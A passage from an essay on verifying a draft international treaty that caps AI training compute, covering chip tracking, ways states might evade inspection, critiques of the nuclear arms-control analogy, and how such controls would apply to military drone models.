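*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty based on these ideas. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and gather them into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place.

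The ban would be strict even by the standards of early 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A short calculation shows how the limits fit together:

t = C / (N × s)

Here t is the time a training run takes, C is the number of operations it needs, N is the number of H100s, and s is the number of operations each H100 performs per second. An H100 running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

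| Computing power | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | About a week | About two years |
| 130 H100s | 21 hours | About three months |
| 1 per cent of the Horinger site | 3.4 hours | About two weeks |
| The whole Horinger site | Two minutes | 3.4 hours |

A permitted group of 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The owner of a site the size of Horinger could break the ban by diverting 1 per cent of its chips for two weeks. Inspectors there would have to check what the chips are running as well as count them, often enough to catch a diversion in time.

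### Ways around the controls

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data will make models trained at the limit more capable. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would fall below the ban in just over three years and below the monitoring threshold in ten. The coalition could lower the limits, but would have to monitor more and more ordinary work. The draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That would be a large concession, because the appeal of tracking chips is that inspectors don't have to police research.

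Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a quicker route. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment. If the examples averaged 5,000 fragments, one pass through them with a model of seven billion weights would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, a sixtieth of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s could do it in about three hours. The small model acquires some of R1's reasoning skill with a tiny fraction of the computing, though it does not match R1. Chip controls could prevent someone from training a more powerful teacher, but that person could still use an existing one.

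A state could also spread a forbidden run over many sites. About 130 H100s could reach the banned level in three months, and nine sites could hold them without any site exceeding the limit of 16. Slow connections between the sites would waste some of the chips' time, so the state would need more than 130 in practice. Still, each site would use only a few tens of kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect.

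Inspectors would then need to know where every chip was, including those already sold. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, only about 11 per cent of which went to Horinger. About 170 Ascend chips would match 130 H100s, so to rule out a hidden stock of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.98 per cent of those sold. They could compare declarations with factory records, as START inspectors did for mobile missiles. Hidden chips would age, as hidden missiles did, but efficient training methods would make them more useful.

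Factory monitoring would be more reliable for new chips, as long as every country that makes them agreed to it. A few foreign suppliers could not cut China off, because Huawei has its own supply. The main limit on that supply is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese plants as well as the Taiwanese ones that make most of the world's advanced chips.

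Hardware inspections could still miss secret data centres. Horinger was easy to study because nobody had tried to hide its cooling towers. At Horinger's power use, 5,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts, and they could reach the banned level in under three days. A host could put them inside a large aluminium smelter, where the plant's own power use would easily conceal theirs, and release the heat into a river. Chip records, whistleblowers and spies would be more likely than satellites to reveal the site.

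### Objections to the nuclear comparison

These gaps give some support to critics of the comparison. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that governments can keep from others, and that computing power is only the closest match. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that governments keep nuclear weapons locked away, while AI is spreading throughout society and is often easy to replicate once someone has paid for the invention. McNamara still accepts that governments can track AI chips as they track weapons-grade uranium.

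I find a related objection more troubling.

Inspectors can monitor a nuclear power station without checking how people use the electricity. But AI chips run users' general-purpose computing jobs directly, so inspectors have to look at those jobs, which may involve medical records or weapon designs. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem high integration.

Supporters reply that only projects using thousands of chips need this scrutiny, so inspectors would leave nearly all users alone. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting such projects would cost no more than nuclear inspections, provided that people could not use ordinary chips to get around the rules. The reply is convincing as long as dangerous models need that much computing, but it weakens as efficiency improves.

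Other critics object on political grounds. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield's plan is compatible with this view because it starts with national rules on large training runs and adds an international agency only later. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. If they are right about that power, states would be more tempted to cheat, and Coe and Vaynman's model implies that inspectors would need a higher chance of catching them.

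Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems politically unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

### Models already in the field

Chip controls are much harder to apply to the drone than to a large training run. Training the drone's declared recognition model might take 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and a single H100 could do that in about three hours.

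Using a finished model takes even less computation. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 billion operations to produce each fragment of a word. A drone base generating a million fragments a day would take almost 2,000 years to perform 10²² operations. The treaty's thresholds would not apply to this use, because they cover only training.

The limit on unmonitored chips would not help much either. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A base could therefore run a very large general-purpose model on a permitted server, and smaller models would fit on the drone itself. The parties could set a lower limit for military bases, but they would then have to search the bases for ordinary computers.

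Chip controls could still restrict which models reach the base. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres so well that a model's weights never leave, and monitoring every use of the model inside. If states did this for all new powerful models, an operator would have to rely on older or smaller ones. Models already published would remain available to everyone.

Monitoring would be most useful if the operator sent drone images or orders to a general-purpose model in a distant data centre. Cankaya designed the system for a similar case, in which an owner secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of requests in the sealed room and look for attack planning, unless the agreement exempted military work. If the operator ran the same model on the base's own server, those taps would record nothing.
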